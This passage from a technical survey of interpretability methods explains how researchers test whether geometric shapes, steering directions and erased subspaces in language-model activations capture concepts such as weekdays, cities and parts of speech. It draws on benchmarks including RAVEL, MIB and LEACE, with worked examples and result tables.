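Here f is a point of the feature, v is a direction, c is a shift and ε is a small number such as 0.1. If half of the points lie on each arm of a cross, a strip along one arm holds half of them, so M is at least 0.5. For points spread evenly around a circle, M is about 0.22. An irreducible feature has a high S and a low M. The groups for days and months in GPT-2 ranked near the top by these criteria.

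Seven tight clusters on a ring would also pass the test, because one coordinate still gives a lot of information about the other at every rotation, and no narrow strip holds most of the clusters. Passing is therefore good evidence against two separate lines, but it can't show whether the weekdays form a loop or the seven discrete states that Gupta and colleagues describe.

### Fitting a hypothesised figure

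Researchers can test for a circle by projecting the activations onto a plane, fitting a centre and a radius, and measuring how far the points lie from the fitted circle. This test is uninformative for a concept with three values, because any three points that aren't on a line lie on some circle. For the weekdays, the order of the points around the circle provides further evidence. Seven days can be arranged around a ring in 360 ways, ignoring rotations and reflections, so the calendar order is unlikely to appear by chance.

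Supervised multidimensional scaling, which Tiblias and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Shape Happens*, compares several figures in the same way. Each hypothesis implies a distance dᵢⱼ between every two labels. If the days form a circle, Sunday and Monday are neighbours. If they form a line from Monday to Sunday, these two days are the furthest apart, and if they form unordered clusters, all days are equally far from one another. The method looks for a linear projection of the activations in which the actual distances d̂ᵢⱼ match the hypothesised ones. The remaining mismatch is called stress, and a common form of it is

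stress = √[ Σ (d̂ᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ² ]

The best-fitting hypothesis is the one with the lowest stress. Tiblias and colleagues applied the method to reasoning about time and found circles, lines and clusters for different kinds of time expression. The results were similar across model families and sizes.

A linear projection from thousands of dimensions can make the same data fit different shapes. Unless the average activations for the seven days of the week lie in a space of fewer than six dimensions, one projection places them exactly on a circle and another places them exactly on a line. Testing on new sentences about the same days won't reveal this problem if each day forms a tight cluster. Restricting the projection to a few leading directions makes the test stricter, as does leaving whole days out of the fitting and checking where they land. Even then, the test can only find the best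 fit among the shapes the researchers tried.

### Shapes that predict what a model writes

The best case for geometric measures comes from experiments in which the shape of the activations predicts the model's outputs. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer-28 activations for all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the square roots of the model's output probabilities, because the straight-line distance between the square roots of two distributions is a standard measure of how much the distributions differ.

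They compared the distance between every pair of answers along the activation curve with the distance along the output curve. They also steered the model from one answer to another by replacing its activation with each of 50 points along either the activation curve or a straight line. At each point, they measured how far the outputs were from the output curve, which represents the model's normal behaviour. Finally, they chose a path along the output curve, searched for activations that would produce it, and used R² to measure how closely those activations followed the activation curve.

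| Task | Correlation with output distances (curve / straight line) | Deviation of steered outputs (curve / straight line) | R² with the activation curve (activations found by search / straight line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

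The curve did better than the straight line in every comparison. When Wurgaft and colleagues steered along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday, while along a straight line the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours.

However, the curve is built to pass through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model would be expected to output those days along the way. A path of straight segments from each day to the next would pass through them too. The results are strong evidence that the arrangement of the days affects the model's output, but weaker evidence that the curve between them does, and they are compatible with seven discrete states. The backward search also covered only 32 leading directions, so other activations outside these might produce the same outputs.

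Wurgaft and colleagues report an even larger contrast in a small video model of a car on a hill, with correlations of 0.99 for the curve and 0.06 for the straight line. But they calculated that model's "output" probabilities from the distances between its activations, which builds in some of the agreement. They acknowledge that in all their language tasks the model's answer was itself a value of the concept, and that they knew the order of the values in advance. Neither is true of a concept such as refusal.

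Sarfati and colleagues found that steering with the wrong shape has a side effect. They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions of the next number closely matched the distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a curve. Linear probes could still tell nine means apart, with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last.

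Sarfati and colleagues then steered the activations for a mean of 300 towards those for 700. When straight-line steering brought the predicted mean to 500, the predictions also became far more spread out. Steering along a curve through the averages moved the mean while keeping the standard deviation close to 100. This side effect of straight-line steering could be anticipated from the curvature, but not from a probe's accuracy. They also couldn't reconstruct the surface for mean and standard deviation together by adding the two separate curves, so a shape that fits one variable may no longer fit when another changes. All of these experiments used numbers, and the researchers leave open whether the findings extend to ordinary language.

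### Shapes in pieces and directions that overlap

Even when a curved shape exists, a recovery method may break it up. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) measures this for SAEs with a restricted R², the variance explained by only the k most useful features. If an SAE captured a two-dimensional shape compactly, about two features would be enough.

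The researchers first tested SAEs on mixtures of 48 artificial shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four features were active at a time, and did worse with fewer or more. The researchers then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the overall variance. For concepts such as days, colours and temperatures, the restricted R² kept rising as features were added, well past the number of dimensions of the shape. When the concept was years, most of the SAEs had some features that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well even if no small group of its features captures the shape.

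Bhalla and colleagues took three features each for colours, days and temperatures and tried to recover the three groups. Cosine similarity between the features' directions failed to separate the groups, while statistics on which features were active together succeeded. The test used only nine features, but there is good reason to expect the result, since two features that span a plane can be perpendicular. Engels and colleagues grouped features by cosine similarity when they searched for multidimensional shapes, so they may have missed some.

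Angles can also mislead when concepts are directions. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that a space with d dimensions has room for at most d perpendicular directions. If a model represents more than d independent concepts, some of their directions must overlap, whichever inner product is used.

In this account, each prompt has its own axis, the difference between its activation with the target concept and without it. A steering vector made from many prompts deviates from this axis. The size of the deviation affects how strongly the vector works, and its direction around the axis determines whether the other concepts in the vector help or hinder the target. Because both distance from the axis and direction around it matter, the proposed shape is a cylinder. The directions that help can't be worked out from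 the axis alone, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis.

Gao and colleagues tested this on 100 concepts with Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. When they shrank the part of the steering vector perpendicular to the axis, the concept appeared only at greater steering strengths, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. In Gemma-2B-IT, the cosine similarity between two prompts' axes did not predict the gap between the steering strengths they needed (correlation −0.034, not significant). The researchers take this as support for their hypothesis, but noisy judgements of when a concept first appears could also hide a real correlation.

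### What a good fit leaves open

A shape can fit the activations well without playing any part in the model's calculations, as GPT-2's circle of weekdays suggests. Wurgaft and colleagues cite work that traces such shapes to the statistics of the training text, where similar days occur in similar contexts. Those statistics could produce a ring whether or not the model uses it. Their evidence that the curve matters comes from steering and could not have come from fitting the curve.

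Geometric measures also can't rank representations of different shapes. A plane always explains at least as much variance as a circle inside it. Researchers could subtract a penalty for each extra dimension, but the size they chose could determine the winner. A spline that passes through the average activation for each value has no error at those points, even if it doesn't match the model's activations between them. A mixture of Gaussians is naturally scored by the likelihood it assigns to the activations, but a plane or curve alone doesn't assign them any likelihood. An SAE's score depends on how many features the researchers allow. These scores have no common scale, so MAxBench compares splines, planes and clouds by the text they make a model write.

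## Testing whether an intervention changes only the target concept

Most steering experiments measure only the concept that researchers are trying to change. If a direction for positive sentiment makes a model write happier sentences, the experiment counts as a success, even if the sentences also switch to the past tense. To detect such side effects, researchers intervene on one concept, measure it and several others, and compare the changes. The intervention is selective if it changes the target concept more than the others, even if the others change somewhat.

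### Steering one feature and measuring every concept

Mueller and colleagues ran such a test on their generated sentences, on which their SAEs had scored well for disentanglement. The sentences vary in four concepts, which have eleven values in total: two voices, two tenses, three sentiments and four domains. For each value, the researchers took the best-correlated SAE feature, as they did for the mean correlation coefficient, and set it to α times its highest activity on the training sentences, with α = 5 in the main experiment.

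The SAE's decoder D turns the altered features back into an activation. Because an SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, using the decoder's output alone would change the activation even without any steering. The researchers therefore add back the reconstruction error ε:

h̃ = D(f with fᵢ = α · max fᵢ) + ε, where ε = h − D(f)

Here h is the original activation and f is the list of its feature activities. Suppose the chosen feature has an activity of 0.5 on the current token and a maximum of 3. Its new value is 15, so the activation moves 14.5 units along the feature's direction and doesn't change in any other way.

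The model then continues from h̃. Linear probes at its last layer give a log-odds score for every concept value, and the researchers subtract the corresponding score from a run without steering. An increase of 1 in the log-odds multiplies the odds of that value by about 2.7. The differences form a matrix S, with a row for each steered feature and a column for each measured concept value.

Mueller and colleagues calculate two scores from this matrix:

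selectivity of feature i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ|

independence of concept i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sⱼᵢ|

Selectivity uses a sum over a row of the matrix and is high if the feature has little effect on other concepts. Independence uses a sum over a column and is high if other features have little effect on the concept. Both sums leave out all values of the target's own concept, because changes to those values aren't side effects. For example, a feature for the science domain should make the news domain less likely.

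Suppose there were only three values to measure, each from a different concept, and steering gave these changes in log-odds:

| Steered feature | Science | Positive | Past tense | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Positive | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Past tense | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Independence | 1.25 | 1.67 | 3.0 | |

The side effects in the first row add up to 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, so the selectivity is 2.0/1.0 = 2.0. The science feature is the most selective of the three, but science is the least independent concept because the other two features also raise it, by 0.9 and 0.7.

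### How selective the features were

The mean selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 and the mean independence from 0.23 to 0.76, depending on the language model, the kind of SAE and how strongly science and positive sentiment were correlated in the SAE's training data. ReLU SAEs did worst, with a mean selectivity between 0.25 and 0.31. Top-K SAEs, which keep only the k most active features for each token, scored between 0.45 and 0.84. Some individual features did much better than these averages, with selectivity as high as 1.29. Steering usually increased the target concept, so the low scores come from side effects.

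These selectivity scores are easy to misread because the denominator grows with the number of concept values tested. A feature for one of the four domains has seven off-target values, so if steering changed all of them as much as the target, its selectivity would be 1/7, or about 0.14. The equivalent figure is 1/8 for a sentiment and 1/9 for a voice or tense. A domain feature's side effects average 57% of its intended effect at a selectivity of 0.25, and 17% at 0.84. The worst average scores are therefore bad, but still better than if steering changed every value equally.

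For the same reason, selectivity scores from studies with different lists of concepts aren't comparable. If researchers added five more values to the example above and the science feature changed each by 0.2, its selectivity would drop from 2.0 to 1.0, although the feature is the same. If the score divided by the average side effect instead of the sum, a feature that changed every concept equally would score 1, however long the list. Because the score is a ratio, a feature that barely changes anything can still score high. A change of 0.02 in the target and a total of 0.01 elsewhere also gives 2.0.

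The side effects may have occurred because the researchers steered features that detect a concept instead of features that produce it. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with features chosen by gradient attribution, which multiplies a feature's activity by the final probe's sensitivity to that feature. The effects on the target became much larger, but selectivity and independence were generally slightly lower. The choice of features is therefore unlikely to explain the poor selectivity.

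Steered text can show what a side effect looks like. Given the prompt "Once upon a time," Gemma-2-2B without steering wrote an anecdote about buying pencils for children. When the researchers steered a science feature, the model wrote about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. When they used an SAE trained on data in which science always came with positive sentiment, the model wrote about a "brave" girl with a heart condition. These are single examples, but they fit the researchers' observation that SAEs trained on such data tended to change several concepts at once.

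### Why additive effects don't guarantee selectivity

Side effects might arise because features interfere with each other inside the model. Mueller and colleagues tested for this with a property they call disjointness. They steered two features separately, added up the two changes in a concept's log-odds, and compared the sum with the change from steering both features at once:

Δᵢ(features i and j together) = Δᵢ(feature i) + Δᵢ(feature j)

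In the table above, the science and positive features raise science by 2.0 and 0.9 when steered separately, so disjointness predicts that steering both will raise it by 2.9. The researchers tried steering strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activity. The predictions closely matched the measured effects for both language models and all three kinds of SAE, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00.

This result is compatible with poor selectivity because the side effects add up too. In the example, positive sentiment would rise by 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1, as predicted, but 0.6 of that increase would come from the science feature. Mueller and colleagues describe disjoint features as ones that affect non-overlapping subspaces and don't interact. Their test can detect only the interaction. If the later layers respond roughly linearly to steering, the effects of any two features will add up, even if the features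 point in the same direction.

For sparse shift autoencoders, the near-perfect R² seems almost automatic, because they and the probes both use the last layer's activations. Steering with two features adds two vectors to the activation, and a linear probe's score for a sum of vectors is the sum of its scores for each vector. The result is more informative for the other SAEs, because half of the model's layers lie between the intervention and the probe. It means researchers can predict the combined effects of two features, including unwanted ones, from their separate effects.

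### Copying part of an activation from another input

Setting a feature to five times its maximum creates an activation that ordinary text would probably never produce. An interchange intervention takes its values from a second input instead. Researchers run the model on a base prompt and a source prompt, then copy one part of the source's activation into the base. For a linear subspace whose basis vectors are the columns of L, this gives

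h̃ = h − LLᵀh + LLᵀh′

where h is the base activation and h′ the source activation. If the subspace is the first coordinate axis, h = (3, 1, 4) and h′ = (0, 2, 6), the result is (0, 1, 4). The copied value is one that the model really computed, although the combination with the rest of the base activation may be new.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* benchmark on copying activations between inputs. They cite work from 2020 that had already done this, and a 2023 extension from individual neurons to features spread over many neurons. They contributed a large dataset in which every item has several attributes, so one intervention can be checked against many questions.

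Suppose researchers think they have found a subspace that holds a city's continent. They run the model on the base prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the values in that subspace with those from the source prompt "Tokyo is a large city". If the model now answers "Asia", the subspace affects the continent. They then make the same replacement while the model completes "People in Paris speak". If the model still answers "French" and not "Japanese", the replacement has not changed the language.

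RAVEL contains 3,552 cities with six attributes each: country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. It also covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The source prompts include sentences from Wikipedia that mention the item without asking for any attribute. The researchers generally keep only the items and questions that the model answers correctly without an intervention, because a change in a wrong answer would be hard to interpret.

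For an attribute A, the scores are

Cause(A) = share of answers about A that change to the source's value

Iso(A) = average, over the other attributes, of the share of answers that keep the base's value

Disentangle(A) = ½ [Cause(A) + Iso(A)]

Suppose copying the "country" subspace changes the country in 80% of cases, but leaves the language unchanged in only 50% and the continent unchanged in 70%. If language and continent are the only other attributes tested, isolation is 60% and the overall score is 70%. Because isolation is an average, it doesn't automatically fall when researchers add more attributes, unlike Mueller and colleagues' selectivity.

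### What RAVEL found

Huang and colleagues compared eight methods on Llama2-7B. Differential binary masking (DBM) learns which individual coordinates of the activation to copy. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a linear subspace, adjusting its directions until copying them gives the answers researchers want. Both train only on the Cause score, while their multi-task versions also train on isolation.

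| Method | Score on new items (%) | Score on new prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task DBM | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An intervention with no effect would score about 50%, because it would never change the target or disturb anything else. PCA, SAEs and the linear probe therefore score no better than leaving the model alone. The score weights Cause and isolation equally, so researchers have to look at them separately to distinguish a feature that does nothing from one that changes everything.

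The supervised methods had an advantage because they learned from interventions like those in the test, and multi-task DAS trained on nearly the same quantity that the benchmark measures. Multi-task DAS was still scored on items or prompts it had not seen, so it did learn something general about the model. The SAE was further disadvantaged because Huang and colleagues used its reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error. They warn that the method becomes less faithful to the model as this error grows.

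Copying more dimensions generally raised Cause and lowered isolation, the two halves of the score. Multi-task DAS reached a high overall score with subspaces of about 4% of the available dimensions. Scores also varied by layer. For the country attribute, Cause was fairly high from layer 8 of the 32, but isolation rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the overall score peaked. Testing only layer 8 would have suggested that the model can't separate a city's country from its other attributes.

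Some pairs of attributes were hard to separate. Even after multi-task DAS training, which is meant to prevent such side effects, copying the subspace for a city's country also changed its language, and copying the subspace for latitude changed longitude. The same pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods, which suggests that the cause is in the model rather than in any one method's training. Language and continent, by contrast, could be separated. When DAS was trained on Cause alone, copying its continent subspace changed the time zone in 62% of cases, but multi-task training removed most of that effect. Poor isolation can therefore come from a badly chosen subspace, so researchers need to try training for isolation before concluding that two concepts share a representation.

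Researchers still use RAVEL, mostly to compare SAEs. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers keep the facts that the model predicts reliably, use probes to find the SAE features for each attribute, and average the Cause and isolation scores. It also describes a related test, targeted probe perturbation, which selects the SAE features most relevant to each class in a dataset and measures changes in classification accuracy. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports a Cause score of 0.6 for its SAEs, roughly double that of other SAEs at similar sparsity. *C²R* (2026) adds a training constraint meant to stop SAEs from splitting or absorbing features, and reports about the same RAVEL score with and without it.

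*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses multi-task DAS on Llama-3.1-8B to separate a city's language from its five other attributes. It samples training pairs about language five times as often as pairs about the others. Choosing such a ratio means deciding how much disturbance to the other attributes to accept in exchange for a stronger effect on language, and the choice can change the learned subspace even if the model stays the same.

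### Testing a hypothesis about the model's computation

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes RAVEL's cities in a larger benchmark with four other tasks. It has one track for finding the parts of a model that perform a task and another for finding where the model represents a particular variable. In the second track, researchers write a simple causal model of the task, which predicts what should happen when a variable changes. They then test whether copying the supposed representation of that variable has the predicted effect on the language model.

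For example, the causal model for adding two-digit numbers has a variable for the carried one. The sum 17 + 25 carries a one and 30 + 47 doesn't. If researchers copy only the carry from the second sum into the first, the answer should change from 42 to 32. An answer of 77 would mean that they had copied too much. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such pairs on which the causal model and the language model give the same answer:

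accuracy = (1/n) Σ [ H(b, X from c) = N(b, F from c) ]

Here b is the base input, c is the source input, H is the causal model with its variable X, and N is the language model with the features F. Each bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

This score combines the intended change and the side effects in one prediction, which works only if copying different variables should produce different outputs on the chosen inputs. For example, in MIB's multiple-choice questions, the causal model first finds the position of the correct answer and then the letter at that position. When the base and source inputs have different positions and different letters, copying the position should make the model give the letter the base has at the source's position, while copying the letter should make it give the source's letter.

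On the easier science questions, copying Gemma-2-2B's whole activation gave the right result for the letter in 100% of cases at the best layer. Copying everything also copies the answer, so this score isn't evidence of a well-isolated representation. For the position, the same intervention was right in only 74% of cases at its best layer and 43% on average across layers, a weakness that a benchmark testing only the letter would have missed. On the same position test, DAS reached 88% at its best layer and 76% on average.

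For the cities, MIB balances the prompts so that half of them ask about the attribute that the researchers are changing. Doing nothing therefore scores 50% here too. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, averaged across layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Method | Continent (%) | Country (%) | Language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) |
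| Selected principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) |
| Selected SAE features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) |
| Whole activation | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) |

The three middle methods all use DBM to select units, so their results differ because of the units DBM can choose from. SAE features did no better than the plain coordinates of the activation, which was the general pattern across MIB's tasks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues used public SAEs trained on general text, so an SAE trained for a narrower purpose might do better. DAS did best, but it is the only method compared that learns its directions from the causal model. Its 57% average for country is a small improvement on doing nothing.

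The carry variable was even harder to find. In Gemma-2-2B the results were at chance, and in Llama-3.1-8B the best method reached 65% at its best layer. The researchers suggest that the models may not use a carry, or may represent it in a non-linear way. Interchange accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, because a low score may mean that the recovery method failed, the assumed shape was wrong, or the causal model doesn't describe the language model.

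*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) follows MIB's protocol for the cities and illustrates why doing nothing is a useful comparison. It finds that accuracy is almost useless as a measure on MIB's task about the indirect objects of sentences, because doing nothing scores within a point of the maximum, as does every method except copying the whole activation. MIB scores that task by the error in predicted logits instead.

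### The same test on images

Side effects are easier to measure in image classifiers, where researchers don't have to choose a token or judge text. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) scores concept directions in image models in two stages. The first evaluates the vectors themselves, including how well they detect a concept and how similar the vectors for different concepts are. The second removes a direction from the image's representation and measures how this affects a classifier. The collateral damage score is the classifier's loss of accuracy on images without the concept.

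In tests using the image model DINOv2 on photographs of faces, difference in means and a method called AurA both detected concepts with an average AUC of 0.83. Removing the difference-in-means directions lowered the classifier's accuracy by 15.3 percentage points, while removing AurA's lowered it by 0.6, a difference that could not be seen from the detection scores alone.

Low collateral damage also doesn't prove that an intervention changes only the target concept. A version of AurA that used SAE features caused a loss of only 0.01 points, but its concept vectors had a cosine similarity of about 1.00 with at least one other concept's vector. Such a direction can't be specific to one concept, yet removing it does almost no harm to this particular classifier.

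### Side effects that the tests miss or misjudge

All of these tests check only the concepts on a list. Mueller and colleagues measured eleven values of four concepts, so a feature with a perfect score might still make the sentences longer or more formal. RAVEL covers six attributes of a city but not its currency or climate. A longer list makes the test stricter, but a high score still shows only that the intervention is selective among the listed concepts. The choice of concepts also matters, because the most likely side effects are on concepts that resemble the target or often occur with it.

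The measurement can also be wrong. Mueller and colleagues' test measures the effect of steering with linear probes, which have the same limitations as any others. The final-layer probes passed the same accuracy checks as the researchers' other probes, but only on sentences without steering. Steering at five times a feature's maximum may produce activations unlike any in the probes' training data. A change in log-odds could then reflect the angle between the steering direction and the probe's weights more than any difference in what the model writes next. RAVEL and MIB's city task avoid this problem by scoring the model's own answer. However, an answer of a word or two gives much less information than eleven probe scores, so each intervention needs many prompts.

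An intervention on one concept should sometimes change others too. In the standard example, researchers change the country of Paris from France to Japan and count it as a success if people there still speak French. But someone who learned that Paris was in Japan might reasonably expect its inhabitants to speak Japanese. Huang and colleagues point out that country also determines continent, so a model that places Paris in both Japan and Europe is inconsistent.

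If a model works out a city's language partly from its country, even a perfect representation of the country would fail RAVEL's isolation test. Changing the country at one layer would change the language at a later one, through the model's normal use of that information. Huang and colleagues mention two benchmarks for editing facts in models, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, that account for such consequences. Behaviour that fails RAVEL's test could therefore pass a benchmark of that kind.

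A link between two concepts doesn't always explain why changing one also changes the other. Knowing a city's latitude does little to predict its longitude, and Huang and colleagues chose the two partly because they are only weakly correlated. If researchers can't change one in the model without changing the other, the model may represent location as a single two-dimensional concept, in which case the researchers were wrong to list the two separately. Before they count a change as a side effect, researchers could make the same intended change in the text and see which other answers the model then revises. Changes that also follow from the text edit would be consequences of the concept, and only the rest would count against the representation.

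A more basic limit is that interchange interventions need a rule for dividing an activation into the part that researchers copy and the part they leave. A linear subspace supplies one, and so do neurons and SAE features. For an affine subspace, the offset b cancels out:

h − LLᵀ(h − b) + LLᵀ(h′ − b) = h − LLᵀh + LLᵀh′

Interchange scores, like principal angles, are the same for two parallel planes. For a cloud or a curve, the shape alone doesn't determine which part of the activation to copy. MIB accepts non-linear ways of dividing activations if they are reversible, but researchers have to construct one for each shape. Steering towards a point on the shape doesn't require such a division, but researchers would still have to measure other concepts in the resulting text to check whether only the target concept changed.

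## Testing by removal whether anything of the concept is left outside

A selective representation can still miss part of the concept. For example, editing along one direction might change only a city's continent, even though the activation also encodes the continent elsewhere. Researchers check for this with concept erasure, in which they delete the representation and examine what remains. If the representation held the whole concept, a new probe should not be able to recover the concept from the edited activations, and the model should no longer be able to use it.

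### Deleting a subspace

For a subspace whose basis vectors are the columns of L, researchers project each activation onto the orthogonal complement, which contains all the directions perpendicular to the subspace:

h⊥ = h − LLᵀh

For a single unit vector v, this is h − (v · h)v.

Suppose activations have two coordinates. Two sentences about animals have the activations (5, 3) and (3, 3), and two sentences not about animals have (−5, −3) and (−3, −3). If a recovery method returns the direction (1, 0), removing it sets the first coordinate to zero, which leaves both animal sentences at (0, 3) and both others at (0, −3). A probe trained before the removal may fail if it relied on the first coordinate, but a new probe can still separate the two groups by the second, so the direction missed part of the concept.

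Another method might return the direction (0.8, 0.6), which points from the average of one group to the average of the other. The dot product of this direction with the animal sentence at (5, 3) is 5.8, and subtracting 5.8 × (0.8, 0.6) leaves (0.36, −0.48). The other animal sentence moves to (−0.36, 0.48). The two sentences without animals move to the same two points, so no probe of any kind can tell the groups apart.

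For an affine subspace, the edit becomes h − LLᵀ(h − b), which differs from the linear edit h − LLᵀh only by adding the same vector, LLᵀb, to every result. A new probe can absorb that vector in its constant term, so the offset doesn't change what information the probe can recover, though it may change the model's output. For a curve or a cloud, researchers could delete the smallest affine subspace that contains it, but if the weekdays form a ring, this would remove the ring's whole plane and any other information encoded there.

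### Repeated projection and LEACE

Deleting the direction that one probe uses often isn't enough, because other directions may carry part of the same information. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), therefore repeats the deletion. It trains a linear classifier, projects the activations onto the directions that don't affect the classifier's output (its nullspace), and trains another classifier on the result. It stops when a new classifier does no better than always predicting the most common label.

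INLP can delete more than it needs to. On the four activations above, a linear support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, would choose the direction (1, 1), because (3, 3) and (−3, −3) are the closest pair. Removing that direction moves these two to the origin, but (5, 3) becomes (1, −1) and (−5, −3) becomes (−1, 1). A second classifier can separate those, so INLP removes their direction too, which leaves nothing of the plane. Removing (0.8, 0.6) alone would have been enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports a similar result on real word vectors. One projection along the difference between the group averages guarded against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the similarities between other words less.

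*LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", proves that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every value of the concept has the same average activation. One half of the proof uses the fact that a linear probe's average output over a group of activations with the same concept value equals its output at the group's average activation. With a convex loss, such as the one used for logistic regression, the group's average loss can't be lower than the loss at that average output. So if all the groups share one average activation, a probe that always gives the output at that average does at least as well.

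The LEACE edit is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average activation and W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P projects onto the directions in which the rescaled activations vary with the concept's labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Among all affine edits that make the group averages equal, this one changes the activations least in mean square. For a concept with K values, it removes at most K − 1 directions. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, a 2018 language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still beat the majority guess.

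### What a linear guarantee leaves out

Suppose that along some coordinate half of the animal activations are at −2, half are at 2, and all non-animal activations are at 0. Both groups average 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove there, but a probe that squares the coordinate separates them perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar difference between linear and nonlinear classifiers in word vectors with a male or female bias. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy had dropped from 100% to 49.3%, while a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

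The guarantee doesn't cover linear scores measured by AUC, which depends only on ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that such a score can still be informative when both groups have the same average. For example, if 90% of the animal activations are at 1, the other 10% are at −9 and everything else is at 0, both groups average 0. A random animal activation still ranks above a random other one 90% of the time, so the AUC is 0.9. The guarantee also holds only for the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender might be unpredictable across all professions but still predictable among nurses.

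Non-linear erasure is meant to remove the information about a concept that linear erasure leaves behind. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaced INLP's linear classifiers with neural networks and used their gradients to decide what to remove. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that earlier non-linear methods remained vulnerable to non-linear probes. Its method minimises the statistical dependence between activations and the concept, but some other information is lost too. Less was lost in more capable models, whose representations were better disentangled.

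According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), existing linear methods come with proofs but are incomplete, while non-linear methods erase more but leave it unclear whether the concept is gone or only harder to find. The paper offers an autoencoder with guarantees that hold, under stated conditions, for the whole population of activations but not for any finite sample. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every non-linear probe without destroying other information is intractable unless researchers know in detail how the data arose, since in the worst case an activation could encode the concept like a cipher.

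None of these erasers tests a shape that another method has recovered. To test such a shape, researchers still have to delete it from the activations and choose which probes to train on what remains. If those probes don't find the concept, a different kind of probe might still find it. Stronger probes find more, but they can also memorise labels, so they need their own controls.

### Measuring what the model loses

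In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed concepts that probes can read and measured how the model's behaviour changed, to find out whether the model uses them. They used INLP to remove a grammatical property from BERT's last-layer activations, then had BERT predict words as usual. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT's accuracy without any removal was 94%.

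| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word accuracy, random directions removed (%) | Word accuracy, property removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
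| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes could detect the ends of phrases with 83% accuracy, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words, so BERT apparently doesn't need it at its last layer. Coarse part of speech is the clearest example of information that BERT does need. Removing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by only about 4. Without part-of-speech information, BERT replaced some function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate".

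The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, both kinds of removal left the same accuracy, 4.67%. They still conclude that grammatical relations are important for word prediction, but these figures hardly show whether accuracy fell because BERT lost that property or because it lost nearly everything else.

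Their second control gives the deleted labels back to the model and retrains its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the labels are enough to make up for the damage. It recovered fully for coarse part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, which suggests that INLP had deleted other information too. The control somewhat overstates recovery, since adding the labels and retraining without any removal also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

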